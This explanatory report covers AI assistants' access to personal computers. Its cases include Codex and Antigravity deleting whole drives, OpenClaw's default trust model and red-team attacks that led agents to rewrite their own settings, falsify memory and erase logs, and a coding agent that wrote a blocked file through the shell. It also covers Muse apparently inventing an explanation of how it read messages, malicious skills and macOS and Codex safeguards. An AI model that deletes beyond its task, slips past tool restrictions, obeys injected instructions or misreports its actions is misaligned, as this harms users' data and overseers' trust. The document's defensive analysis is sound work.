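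Administrator rights may have made a difference in some reports of emptied system drives. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a student describes giving Codex full access and asking it to delete unneeded files in a project. Codex began deleting files across the C: drive instead. The student noticed only when "permission denied" errors appeared. By then about 700 GB was gone, including the student's own data, and the student later had to repair Windows. Some files evidently could not be deleted, either because of their permissions or because another program had them open.

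*CRITICAL BUG*, a July 2026 post on Google's developer forum, reports that Antigravity destroyed system and user data on a Windows 11 laptop. If the assistant was running with administrator rights, running it without them would probably have protected Windows but not the user's documents.

The account type matters more for recovery. Deleting Windows snapshots requires administrator rights, so an unelevated assistant cannot delete them along with the files. An external drive that the user can write to has no such protection. Tassos's backup survived because the command targeted only D:, and the same command run on the backup drive might well have deleted the backup.

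People without a backup turn to undelete software. Deleting a file usually marks its space as free without immediately erasing the contents, so the software can search the disk for what remains. The original names and folders may be gone, though. In *Antigravity Delete My C*, a user who lost a C: drive describes recovering 500,000 unnamed files in 300 folders and then giving up. The user also lost the recovery phrases for their cryptocurrency savings.

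### How much access a task uses

In several of these cases, the assistant could access far more than its task required. In *TClone*, Huang, Asch and colleagues (2026) measured this gap on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks in browsers, office programs, media players and programming tools. They had a person and an AI agent called Agent S3 do the same tasks, then compared the files and system calls each used. A system call is a request from a program to the core of the operating system, for example to open or delete a file.

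An unrestricted machine exposed more than 400 system calls and over 100,000 files. The person and the agent each used roughly a quarter of the system calls and touched orders of magnitude fewer files than were available.

These figures show how much access a restriction could remove, but they are a poor measure of danger. The file count covers the whole file system, including parts that an ordinary account can usually read but not delete. It also counts a wedding photograph and a font equally. Benchmark tasks run on prepared machines, whereas a personal computer would hold many more files that its owner cares about. A single system call is enough to delete a file, and many harmless tasks need that same call.

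Huang and colleagues use recordings of people working in each application to build a list of what an agent may access there. They acknowledge that the recordings miss some of what agents do, because agents also use Python scripts and other automation tools that people don't. They leave installing packages and changing system settings to separate rules because the access those tasks need is so irregular.

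Such a list might well have stopped Antigravity from emptying a drive, but it would have done little for Gupta or Davidov, whose assistants damaged the files they were supposed to organize. TClone addresses mistakes of that kind by starting the agent in a duplicate of the user's whole workspace, including open programs, and leaving the original alone. The user can then discard the duplicate or accept its changes.

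Making duplicates quickly is the hard part. On an ordinary desktop PC, TClone took about 10 seconds to make 16 duplicates, while CRIU, an existing tool for saving and restoring running programs, took more than 50 seconds. The experiments measured speed and memory use, not how often the system would prevent a loss in practice. TClone also cannot take back an email or a payment, and it might not be able to undo a deletion that has already spread through a cloud service.

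*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) applies a similar idea to files alone. Its system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them, and takes snapshots so that the agent can undo individual commands. In the Gemini CLI case, the original files would still have existed when Gupta went looking for them. This protection depends on the user noticing what is missing before accepting the changes.

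### How often it happens

Incident reports are not enough to calculate a rate of accidental deletion per task or per user. OpenAI said it had investigated a "handful" of cases and described them as extremely rare, but it did not give the number of full-access sessions in which nothing went wrong. The reports are also not enough to determine which company's assistant is safest, because a product with more users, or users who more often turn off confirmations, will produce more accidents even if its model is equally careful.

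The public cases are also unrepresentative. An investor who loses family photographs, or a founder with a large following, gets press coverage. Someone who restores a folder from a backup has less reason to post about it, and someone who hasn't opened the folder since the deletion may not know that anything is missing. Some people may also blame the assistant for a deletion that another program caused.

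OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, its published account of the model's testing, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions slightly more often than GPT-5.5 in simulations of internal use at OpenAI. Those actions include deleting data but also other behavior, so the result doesn't show how often people lose files on their own computers. To measure that, a vendor would have to count destructive mistakes in a random sample of real sessions, including those nobody complained about.

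## OpenClaw: an assistant with the user's full authority

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs continuously and takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. Its owner may therefore be out when it acts, whereas most of the people who lost files to an assistant had just given it a job and were waiting for the result. The project dates from November 2025. By May 2026 it was the sixth most-starred project on GitHub, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*.

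### Its parts and the account they run under

The gateway runs continuously. It holds the settings, the credentials and the connections to messaging services, and it passes each incoming message to the agent core. The core builds a prompt from the message, the earlier conversation and some memory files, then sends it to a language model. If the reply contains a tool request, the core runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. This continues until the model gives a final answer. A timer can start the same loop, so OpenClaw can check a mailbox every morning without the user asking each time.

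The tools run shell commands, change files, operate a browser and send messages. A skill is a set of written instructions for a type of job, and may include its own programs. People publish skills on ClawHub, a public registry. The memory files are ordinary text files in a workspace folder. One contains operating instructions and another describes the assistant's persona. OpenClaw adds them to the prompt in later sessions.

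OpenClaw runs under the account that started its gateway, which on a personal computer is presumably the owner's everyday account. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* explains that by default it runs shell commands on the computer without asking for approval. Sandboxing is also off by default, according to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*. OpenClaw therefore has its owner's access to documents, SSH keys and any website where the browser is signed in.

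OpenClaw normally needs someone's approval to get administrator rights, and an elevation prompt may go unanswered while the user is away. Rented Linux servers are a common exception because many let the default account use sudo without a password, so OpenClaw could run any command there as root.

Anyone allowed to message the assistant gets some use of its owner's account, because the operating system checks the gateway's rights regardless of who sent the message. An owner can restrict who may message the assistant, but OpenClaw warns that everyone who can message an assistant with tools shares its authority. By default, an unsandboxed assistant can also read every conversation on its gateway, including other people's. OpenClaw recommends separate gateways for people who don't trust each other, ideally under separate operating-system accounts.

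### Sandboxing and "elevated" commands

An owner can sandbox every conversation, or only those outside the main chat, such as group chats. The usual method is Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers. By default, these containers have no network connection and no access to the assistant's normal workspace. The owner can share more folders with them, but OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* lists locations that the software blocks, including the folders that usually hold SSH and Amazon cloud keys.

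The gateway and its credentials stay outside the sandbox, as do plugins, which are extensions that run inside the gateway's process. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* calls the sandbox "not a perfect security boundary" but says it substantially limits access to files and processes.

OpenClaw also has a setting called "elevated". OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* explains that an elevated command leaves the sandbox and runs on the host computer. The command has the rights of the gateway's account, and the setting doesn't add administrator rights. If sandboxing is already off, commands run on the host anyway, so turning elevated mode off gives no protection. A stronger version of the setting skips approval requests for the rest of the session.

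Owners can also remove tools by name, but if they remove the tool for writing files and leave the shell, the assistant can still write files with shell commands. OpenClaw also has broader modes. "Read only" blocks all commands, "Ask me" has a person review commands that are not on an approved list, and "Auto-review" has a language model review them. On Windows, owners can also use Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which enforce limits on access to files and network addresses.

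### One trust domain

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* compares the parts of such an assistant with those of an operating system. The model corresponds to a user, and the software around it corresponds to the kernel, the core of an operating system, which must check the user's requests. Tools correspond to system calls, skills to programs, the prompt to memory, files to storage, the gateway to the network interface and timers to the scheduler.

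The comparison with a kernel does not extend to enforcement. A kernel has rights that ordinary programs lack, so a program cannot switch off the kernel's checks. In OpenClaw, with its default settings, the model's requests, the agent core, the tools, the memory files and the file checks all belong to one trust domain, a set of parts with no enforced boundary between them. They share the user's account, so the operating system's account permissions do not stop a command run by one part from altering another part's files.

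OpenClaw's tools put their results into a single prompt, so text from a web page that one tool fetched can influence the command that the next tool runs. By contrast, programs chained together in a shell each have their own memory and pass on only their output.

The researchers tested OpenClaw and three similar assistants with 16 attacks. They installed each assistant in a virtual machine and restored the machine to a clean state before every attack. They judged the results by monitoring what the assistant did to the system, because the assistant's own report could be wrong. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three tries.

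OpenClaw version 2026.4.15, with default settings, failed all 16 tests. The attacks got it to reveal a secret from a file in the home folder, rewrite its own code and settings, falsify its memory and erase its logs. IronClaw, a rewrite that emphasizes security, and Nanobot, a deliberately small assistant, each failed seven.

NemoClaw, Nvidia's version, runs OpenClaw inside a container and failed 11. The container stopped attacks on OpenClaw's code, its settings and the credentials in the home folder. But it didn't separate the parts of OpenClaw from each other, so one person could still get a secret that another had told the assistant, and a skill could still overwrite the assistant's memory.

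OpenClaw's score probably overstates the danger to someone who uses it alone. In 11 of the 16 attacks, the attacker was already allowed to message the assistant, and OpenClaw does not claim to protect people with that permission from each other. But someone without that permission could give some of the same instructions through a prompt injection in an email.

The results also depended on the model. The main tests used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only five of the 16 attacks on OpenClaw worked without changes. The researchers did not adapt the others, partly to save money, so a determined attacker might get more of them to work. A more cautious model is less likely to issue a harmful command, but if it does, the account's permissions still allow it.

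OpenClaw has since closed one of the gaps. According to a record in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, version 2026.4.23 restricts which settings the assistant can change through the gateway's own tool. Under OpenClaw's rules, according to the same record, the model "is not a trusted principal". By October 2026 that tool could no longer write settings at all. The assistant now has to send such requests to a separate setup component, but with the default full access, this component makes permitted changes without asking the owner. An unsandboxed shell command could presumably still edit the settings file directly, since it runs under the account that owns the file.

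### Rules and secrets within the assistant's reach

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, studied this problem in the coding assistants Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. The title is a metaphor based on Ring 0, a processor's most privileged mode, which is normally reserved for the kernel. The assistants had their users' rights, not the kernel's, but nothing inside them separated trusted instructions from untrusted ones.

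The researchers took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for each one in the assistants. They found 11 in essentially the same form and found no counterpart for 65, most of which were protections. These totals depend heavily on judgment, because 84 of the verdicts came from analyzing documentation and design, not from experiments.

The researchers then ran 13 experiments in containers without internet access. In some runs, a script replaced the model and requested specific actions, which showed what the software would block regardless of the model's choices. In others, a real model, GPT-6.1 Sol, chose the actions, and the researchers repeated each of these runs five times.

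With permission checks off, all three assistants could change their own settings files in every run. Gemini CLI could also do so in a more restricted mode. The experiment did not establish that the assistants would then follow the altered settings. The attack on Sourcegraph's Amp, however, relied on Amp changing its own settings file.

An assistant can also get around a rule without changing it. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder even with permission checks off. There was no attacker in any of the five runs, but the model still used a shell command each time to write the file its task required, in four runs after the file tool had blocked the write.

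The researchers also tested access to secrets in environment variables, which are values a program receives when it starts. These often include API keys, the passwords that programs use for online services. Under all three assistants, a process could read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user. When the researchers asked for such a secret, Codex CLI printed it in five of five runs and Claude Code in four of five. Gemini CLI masked the secret in its replies every time but still had access to it.

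Li and colleagues judge protections by a 1972 standard, which requires a check on access to be impossible to bypass, impossible for the checked program to alter, and simple enough to verify. The file tool's rule fails the first condition when a shell is available, and a settings file that the assistant can edit fails the second. An instruction in the prompt fails all three, because the model may not follow it and injected text can override it.

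The experiments did not include OpenClaw, but much of the same reasoning applies to its default setup. OpenClaw keeps WhatsApp credentials, model keys and conversation logs under the user's home folder, and warns that any process with access to the disk can read the logs. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026) reports that the August release added a secrets store but left it unencrypted on disk. Encryption would protect the data on a stolen disk or in a copied backup but, as with Chrome's sessions, might do little against a program running as the same user.

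### Malicious skills and exposed gateways

Attackers began using skills within months of OpenClaw's release. In February 2026, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills. That June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more, including two that installed infostealers on Macs. These programs collect saved passwords and similar data.

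TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described a slower method in August. The security company Zenity Labs found that attackers had copied existing AI skills and only later added code to steal credentials, so reading a skill before installing it would not have revealed the theft code. One family of skills had 1.7 million downloads, but a download does not necessarily mean stolen credentials, and one computer may account for several downloads.

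A program that comes with a skill can copy SSH keys or the assistant's credentials without an elevation prompt. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) describes how an attacker might then use the stolen credentials through a service's normal interface, where the activity resembles ordinary automation. To keep access, the attacker might change the assistant's stored instructions, add a scheduled task or authorize another application on the victim's online account, and a standard account prevents none of the steps in this attack.

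An attacker doesn't need to publish a skill if a gateway accepts connections from the internet without authentication. Anyone who finds such a gateway can give it orders as the owner would. By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, and it requires authentication to accept them from anywhere else. But if an owner puts the gateway behind a proxy, a program that forwards outside connections, a stranger's request can look as if it came from the same computer. OpenClaw has added checks for this, though they depend partly on the owner configuring the proxy correctly.

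A stranger who controls an OpenClaw gateway gets one person's files and online sessions if the gateway runs under a standard account, but the whole machine if it runs as root.

OpenClaw's code has had many flaws. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* counted more than 100 published vulnerabilities by April 2026, five of them critical. A later audit by the security company Trail of Bits found 24, none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). Some arose because permissions did not carry over properly from one step of a request to the next, and others because the assistant checked one resource and then acted on a different one. OpenClaw fixed all those it considered actionable. The fixes make its optional restrictions more reliable, but few of those restrictions are on by default.

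### What the developers count as a vulnerability

OpenClaw's developers do not regard the default access as a flaw. They call running commands without approval "intentional UX", a deliberate choice about the user's experience. They say most failures amount to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." They normally close reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past a sandbox, an authentication check or another stated rule.

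This policy is defensible. No developer can promise to prevent every prompt injection, so a report that a model obeyed a malicious email may not identify anything to fix in OpenClaw's code. Many OpenClaw users also want an assistant that can run commands.

However, the defaults fit poorly with the developers' own security advice. The developers tell owners to assume that someone can manipulate the model and to design the setup to limit the damage, yet a new installation gives the model an unsandboxed shell under its owner's account. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* argues that software should be secure by default because ordinary users cannot be expected to understand the consequences of each setting. That argument seems especially strong for OpenClaw, because its owners have to learn that "elevated" has nothing to do with administrator rights and that removing the write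 tool doesn't prevent writing.

### A separate account or computer

Microsoft advises against running OpenClaw on an ordinary personal or work computer. It recommends that organizations trying it use a dedicated virtual machine or a separate physical computer, with non-privileged credentials created for the purpose and no sensitive data. For an assistant shared by a company team, the OpenClaw project recommends a dedicated machine, virtual machine or container, with its own operating-system user and browser profile. It warns against signing that assistant in to personal Apple or Google accounts or a personal password manager. Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, notes that OpenClaw has limited built-in controls and recommends giving it only the privileges it needs.

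The table compares the options for an OpenClaw installation that an attacker has managed to steer. It assumes default settings and no administrator rights.

| Can the attacker, through OpenClaw... | Owner's account | Separate standard account | Separate computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| read or delete the owner's documents? | Yes | Only where file permissions allow it | Only if the owner shares or synchronizes them |
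| copy the owner's SSH keys? | Yes | No | No |
| copy OpenClaw's own credentials and logs? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| misuse online accounts OpenClaw is signed in to? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| try to exploit flaws in the owner's operating system? | Yes | Yes | Only over the network |
| contact other devices on the home network? | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless it is on a separate network |

A separate standard account is free and protects most of the data on a personal computer. Its main weakness is files outside the owner's home folder, such as those on Tassos's D: drive. The owner also has to remember to start OpenClaw from the second account.

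A virtual machine gives protection closer to that of a separate computer, as long as the owner doesn't share the home folder with it. Either one also makes recovery easier, because the owner can erase it and start again without losing personal files.

None of these arrangements limits what OpenClaw can do with an online account. If someone installs it on a spare laptop and signs it in to their main email account to sort messages, an attacker's email could still cause it to forward private correspondence. The email could also cause it to request a password reset for another website and read the link that arrives. Documents the owner keeps on another computer are exposed too if copies are attached to old messages.

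Owners can limit the damage OpenClaw could do through an online account by restricting its access to that account. They could give it its own email address and forward only the messages it needs. For other services, they can use access tokens that expire quickly or allow only particular actions. OpenClaw's cloud workers similarly run coding jobs on temporary machines with credentials that last ten minutes. These restrictions make the assistant less convenient, and some jobs leave little to restrict, such as managing a whole mailbox, which requires permission to read all of it.

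Microsoft recommends rebuilding the machine regularly, and immediately if the assistant behaves strangely. The owner also has to revoke, with each online service, any credentials an attacker has copied and any applications the attacker has authorized, because rebuilding the machine doesn't cancel them.

Restoring a backup can also bring back an attacker's instructions. Microsoft suggests backing up OpenClaw's workspace folder, which includes the memory files but not credentials. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, text that an assistant wrote to a memory file reappeared in the model's input at the next session, and deleting the file left a copy in the conversation log. If an attacker has planted an instruction in the memory files, a rebuilt OpenClaw could read it again the first time it starts, so the owner should check those files before restoring them.

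## Meta's Muse and Full Disk Access on the Mac

When a program tries to open a file, macOS checks the account's permissions, as Windows and Linux do, and also checks which application is making the request. A program therefore does not automatically get all of its user's access to files. Apple calls the second check Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC). It protects some data that account permissions leave open to every program a user runs, including mail, messages and browsing history.

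In September 2026 a journalist reported that Muse, an assistant from Meta, had read private messages on a Mac without permission. Developers who looked into the report concluded that the journalist had probably given Muse the permission it needed, Full Disk Access, without remembering or understanding it. On October 2 Apple announced that it would make Full Disk Access harder to grant.

### A check on each application

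TCC has separate permissions for reading the user's contacts, recording the screen, controlling other apps and opening protected files. MacRumors' *Apple Details Upcoming Privacy and Security Protections in macOS Mojave* (2018) reports that Apple began requiring consent for access to the mail database, message history, Safari data and backups. macOS now also protects the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders and removable drives. The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025) explains that the rules apply to each app and are separate from file permissions. Two apps under the same account can therefore have different access to the same folder.

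The Eclectic Light Company's *Gaining access to privacy-protected folders* (2025) describes two ways a user can approve access, intent and consent. When a user picks a document in an Open or Save window, macOS treats the choice as intent and gives the app access to that document without a prompt. An app that searches a folder on its own needs consent for the folder. Assistants mostly need consent, because they choose which files to open. A user who wants help with three documents may therefore end up sharing every document in the folder.

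In System Settings, under Files & Folders, people can view and change each app's permission to access particular folders, according to Apple's *Mac User Guide*. Full Disk Access covers nearly all protected files at once.

Command-line programs have no window in which to show a prompt, so macOS looks for the app responsible for them. The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026) calls this the attribution chain. For a command typed in Terminal, the responsible app is usually Terminal, and the command gets whatever access Terminal has. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025) notes that many people give Terminal Full Disk Access for this reason. If they later start a coding assistant there, it inherits that access from the app rather than from their account and can read their mail and messages, even if they approved Terminal years earlier for some other job.

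### How Full Disk Access differs from administrator rights

An app with Full Disk Access still runs under the user's account and doesn't gain administrator rights. The Eclectic Light Company points out that it can't override file permissions or access control lists. An assistant with Full Disk Access therefore can't open another user's private files, install a driver or change system-wide settings. Root access doesn't automatically include Full Disk Access, either. If Terminal lacks the permission, a command run there with sudo normally still can't read the mail folder.

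For the owner of a personal Mac, granting an app Full Disk Access may be more serious than granting it root access. Full Disk Access lets an app read years of correspondence without running as root. It also has no read-only form, so an assistant that can search the message history can also delete it.

An app with Full Disk Access could once gain further permissions by editing the database in which TCC records the user's choices. Michael Tsai, in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*, quotes a post explaining that macOS 27 moved this database out of reach. The same release began protecting the data folders of some other apps. The post's writer noticed this when Terminal could no longer open Firefox's profile folder, which holds saved passwords and sessions.

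An assistant that operates the screen needs a different permission, which macOS 27.2 calls Device Control and Data Access. According to Apple's description, relayed in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026), an app with this permission can send email, record the screen, control any other app and monitor the keyboard. Monitoring the keyboard could help an attacker get administrator rights, since the user may type an administrator's password. macOS hides many password fields from this monitoring, but probably not every place where someone might type a password.

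### The accusation and Meta's answer

Meta launched Muse for phones and the web on September 8, 2026. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), each user gets a private virtual machine on Meta's infrastructure, and Meta can use their queries unless they opt out.

The Mac version followed on September 18. It can work with files, messages, calendars, notes and mail, among other things, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in *Meta AI for Mac and Muse* (Tsai, 2026). ChatGPT had already gained access to Messages in August through a plugin for reading and sending texts, according to *ChatGPT Can Now Read Your Entire Message History* (Brittiney V, 2026). Muse does much of its work on Meta's servers, so what it reads on a Mac presumably ends up there too.

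Later that month Jason Aten, a contributing editor at the business magazine Inc., posted screenshots in which Muse asked about a conversation he was having in Messages. Aten said he had not given it access to his messages. When he asked how it knew, Muse replied, "I saw the notification previews, not your message history." It had no good answer when he asked how it was getting the previews.

Aten then reported in Inc. that Muse had read his private messages, and the claims grew stronger as the story spread. AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) accused Muse of "stealing" past and present messages and uploading them to Meta's cloud even after users had told it not to.

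By September 30 Meta had disputed the claim. Its vice president of communications, Andy Stone, said Muse could read messages only if the user had turned on both Full Disk Access, which macOS controls, and the Messages connector, a setting in Muse.

Aten replied that he had explicitly declined to connect Messages, but found it enabled when he later checked Muse's settings. His account of Full Disk Access is less clear. Nick Heer (2026), in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, read Aten's second article as suggesting that Aten had turned the permission on and then off again, though Aten doesn't say so directly. Jeff Johnson, a Mac developer, thought Aten was still denying that he had ever granted it.

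### What the tests ruled out

Two developers tried to find out whether Muse could have read the messages without Full Disk Access. *Muse privacy and trust* (Manton Reece, 2026) describes one test, which used Reece's own app, Micro.blog for Mac. Like Muse, the app runs without a sandbox. Reece added code that tried to open the Messages database directly, and macOS blocked the attempt.

Reece then tested whether Muse could have read the database by controlling Terminal, if Terminal already had Full Disk Access. In Reece's prototype, macOS showed a prompt before letting one app control the other. Reece argued that Aten would have noticed that prompt.

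*Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Johnson, who installed Muse in a fresh macOS virtual machine and recorded what a new user sees. An app cannot give itself Full Disk Access or make macOS show a standard request for it. Muse could only open the right page of System Settings, where the user had to grant the permission by hand. Johnson concluded that if Muse had uploaded the Messages database, Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point, and that there was "no other plausible explanation".

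Together, the tests make it very unlikely that an ordinary app could have read the database without Full Disk Access. They can't rule out a macOS flaw that neither developer knew about, and neither developer examined Aten's own Mac. But such a flaw is much less likely than Aten having granted access and forgotten. Tsai also thought that Muse had asked for Full Disk Access and that Aten either forgot granting it or didn't understand what he was doing.

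The tests do not resolve Aten's other complaint. The Messages connector is part of Muse, and macOS does not enforce it. Once Muse had Full Disk Access, only Meta's software prevented it from reading messages after the user had declined. If a bug turned the connector on, or if Muse ignored the setting, both Aten and Johnson could be right. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) reports that Meta employees have since raised concerns that Muse might be mixing up conversations between accounts, so errors of this kind seem plausible.

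It is also unclear whether Aten turned Full Disk Access off and, if he did, whether Muse could still read messages afterward. Heer wrote that continued access would point to a possible security problem in macOS. A simpler possibility is that Muse copied some messages while the permission was on. Turning it off would not delete copies on Meta's servers.

Muse's own account does little to settle the matter. Reece thought it had plainly made up the story about notifications.

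The Mac security researcher Patrick Wardle found a separate weakness in Muse itself. Another program on the same Mac could change a hidden Muse setting to send the user's dictation to an attacker's server. The attacker could then record spoken requests and obtain the token that signs in to the victim's Muse account. A malicious program without Full Disk Access might therefore reach protected files through Muse, making Muse a confused deputy. TCC would receive requests only from Muse, which the user had approved.

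### Apple's October announcement

John Gruber (2026), in *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*, reproduces in full Apple's October 2 post, "Updates to Full Disk Access in macOS". Apple wrote that Full Disk Access exists so that backup apps can work, and that some developers were using it in ways that exposed everything on a system without users fully understanding this. Access to messages also affects the other people in the conversation, who never agreed to it. Apple expected the risks to grow as AI agents became more capable and autonomous.

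The post promised additional controls so that people could grant Full Disk Access only through "very explicit user action". It didn't name Meta, though Gruber took it to be a response to Muse and similar assistants. Pogorelec (2026) noted in *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* that the post gave no date for the controls and didn't describe them. Because the post mentioned only backup apps as a legitimate use, Heer wondered whether Apple might eventually take the permission away from all other apps.

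Gruber worried about losing useful apps but thought Apple had a real problem to solve. An iPhone user can agree to every request an app makes and the app still can't read their email or iMessages, because iOS has no permission for that. On a Mac, agreeing to every request exposes almost the whole startup drive. Gruber argued that many Mac owners expect the protection they get on their phones, so they click OK. This seems a plausible explanation of how someone could give Muse Full Disk Access and later be sure they hadn't, although Gruber had no figures on how many people this had happened to.

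### What changed in macOS 27.3

The details came with the second test version of macOS 27.3, which Apple released to developers on November 16. *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) describes the new procedure, in which the user first has to click a plus button and find the app on the disk. Previously, apps that had tried to open protected folders usually appeared in the list already, with a switch beside them. Chawake (2026), in *macOS could make Full Disk Access harder for apps to get*, had found signs of this change in the software's code a week earlier.

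macOS then offers "Choose Folders" as the default, which limits the app to the folders the user selects. Someone who wants to grant everything has to click "Bypass System Protections" instead, and then a red OK button for each type of data the app could reach. Only after that does the button for Full Disk Access become active, and the user still has to enter a password.

Apple also split Device Control and Data Access into two settings. Accessibility is now meant for assistive technology, and the new System & App Protection Override is for automation tools. Hackett explains that the new setting lets a user allow an assistant to control Mail but not Messages. *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds that users can require an app to ask each time, and that macOS shows an indicator when one app is controlling another.

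These screens would probably have helped in a case like Aten's. Someone who has to click a red button specifically for messages is much less likely to believe afterward that they never shared them. But the change applies only to new requests. If someone gave Muse Full Disk Access in September, it stays on after the update unless they turn it off.

### The developers' objections

Before the beta, Tsai had argued that a scarier warning would not fix the permission itself. Many apps that aren't backup programs depend on Full Disk Access, including all but one of Tsai's own. His spam filter, SpamSieve, needs to read mail but not messages or browsing history, and it could not request access to mail alone. Tsai made the same point about Muse. People install it to find things in their mail or messages, but they have to grant Full Disk Access to share any of that data.

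The option to choose folders answers much of that objection, at least for users who know which folders to pick. Apple advises anyone who isn't sure to contact the app's developer. That may work for a spam filter, but an assistant's developer doesn't know what its users will ask it to do. Tsai would also like a read-only option. This wouldn't keep Muse from reading private messages, but it could let an assistant search a photo collection without being able to delete it.

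Tsai also complained that apps have no standard way to request Full Disk Access. When an app asks for access to contacts, macOS shows a dialog that includes the developer's reason for asking. An app that needs Full Disk Access has to write its own instructions and send the user to System Settings. Tsai argued that this makes deception easier, because people get used to following an app's directions and most of the text they read comes from the app rather than Apple.

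The beta shows users more of Apple's warnings, but it adds no standard way for an app to request the folders it needs, and an app still can't detect which ones the user has chosen. An assistant that lacks access to a folder may therefore have trouble telling the user what is missing, and its developer may still find it easiest to tell users to turn on access to everything.

Tsai's complaint about records matters most for the Muse dispute. If an app asks for Full Disk Access to read mail and then alters a backup, the user has no way to see that it did. A dated list of the protected files Muse had opened might have settled in minutes the week-long argument among Aten, Meta and several developers, but the beta doesn't provide one. Federico Viticci (2026) reports in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* that the menu bar now lists the apps that have Full Disk Access.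 This could remind users of a permission they had forgotten, but it doesn't show what an app did with it.

Some early testers find the new reminders annoying. Pogorelec quotes one who wanted to hide them for apps they had approved, such as window managers. Viticci says a Terminal command apparently turns off the indicator for apps that control others. If so, an assistant with shell access could presumably run the command too.

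TCC also has reliability problems. Tsai still hears from customers whose apps don't appear in the list after they add them. Sometimes the only fix is to restart the Mac in recovery mode and turn off System Integrity Protection, which limits what root can do. Tsai says the user then has to grant every permission for every app again, which makes it harder to read each warning carefully.

Heer's main concern was competition. Siri has been able to read and send messages since the iPhone 4S, and in macOS 27 users have to exclude any app they don't want Siri or Apple Intelligence to access, whereas Muse needs permission first. Heer did not think Apple was tightening Full Disk Access to protect Siri, but he worried that platform owners could use privacy arguments to hold back rivals. He also pointed out that iCloud backups by default include message histories in a form Apple can decrypt, which is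 hard to reconcile with Apple's concern for the other people in a conversation.

The beta supports part of this. Viticci notes that Apple's new Siri AI has comparable access to a user's data but does not go through the same screens or appear in the Full Disk Access list. Rival assistants can still get full access, but it takes more clicks. Viticci thinks the folder option could attract people who don't trust Meta or OpenAI with the whole disk, if those companies support it.

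Mac users already rely on Apple not to misuse their messages, because it writes the operating system, and a permission prompt for Siri would not change that. This is a reasonable case for treating Apple's software differently, but it doesn't address prompt injection, which works regardless of who made the assistant. A malicious email could try to steer Siri just as it could try to steer Muse, so Apple's concern about increasingly autonomous agents seems to apply to its own. If Siri appeared in the same list, with the same choice of folders, users could limit what such an email could reach.

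## ChatGPT and Codex: sandboxed commands and permissions others can borrow

OpenAI's ChatGPT app, like Muse, runs under its user's account, but by default OpenAI has the operating system put tighter limits on the commands the app runs.

The desktop app has three parts, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*. Chat answers questions, Work produces things like reports and spreadsheets, and Codex writes and runs code. Work and Codex can both use files on the computer.

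### What a command can do by default

OpenAI engineer David Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex starts with its user's full permissions. The sandbox then reduces them for each command. By default, a command can read files almost anywhere the user can, but it can change files only in the workspace and cannot use the internet. The workspace is the folder where the user started Codex, plus the system's temporary folders. Any program the command starts has the same limits.

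A few folders stay read-only even inside the workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. These include `.git`, which holds a project's version history, and `.codex`, which can hold Codex's settings. Keeping the settings read-only prevents attacks like the one on Sourcegraph's Amp, but only while the sandbox is on.

These defaults protect files from damage much better than they keep them private. A sandboxed command can read a tax return or an SSH key, and whatever it prints goes to the model on OpenAI's servers. The network rule stops the command from sending the key anywhere else, but a later command could send it if the user approves internet access. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, users can make particular files unreadable to Codex, but they have to do this before a command reads them.

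Codex can search the web without giving commands network access. By default, it searches an OpenAI-maintained index rather than live pages, which makes it harder for an attacker to plant an instruction for a particular user. OpenAI still advises people to treat the results as untrusted.

On macOS, Codex uses Seatbelt, a sandboxing system that comes with every Mac. On Linux it uses bubblewrap, which gives a program a restricted view of the file system, and seccomp, which blocks selected system calls. Windows had no ready-made equivalent that suited Codex, so OpenAI built its own.

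### When a command needs more

If Codex needs to download a software library to finish a job, the command would fail in the sandbox, so Codex has to request an exception. The permission mode determines what happens next, according to OpenAI's *权限* (the Chinese edition of its permissions page) as of September 2026. In the standard mode, the app pauses and the user decides. Auto-review sends the request to another AI model. Full access removes both the sandbox and the requests. Auto-review and full access each appear in the app's menu only after the user enables that mode in Settings.

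Auto-review changes who approves exceptions to the sandbox's limits, but not the limits themselves. The reviewing model checks for attempts to steal data, find credentials, weaken the computer's security or destroy things. It rejects requests it rates as critical risks and allows high-risk ones only if the user has authorized them clearly enough. If the review crashes or times out, the command doesn't run. OpenAI warns that the reviewer can make mistakes.

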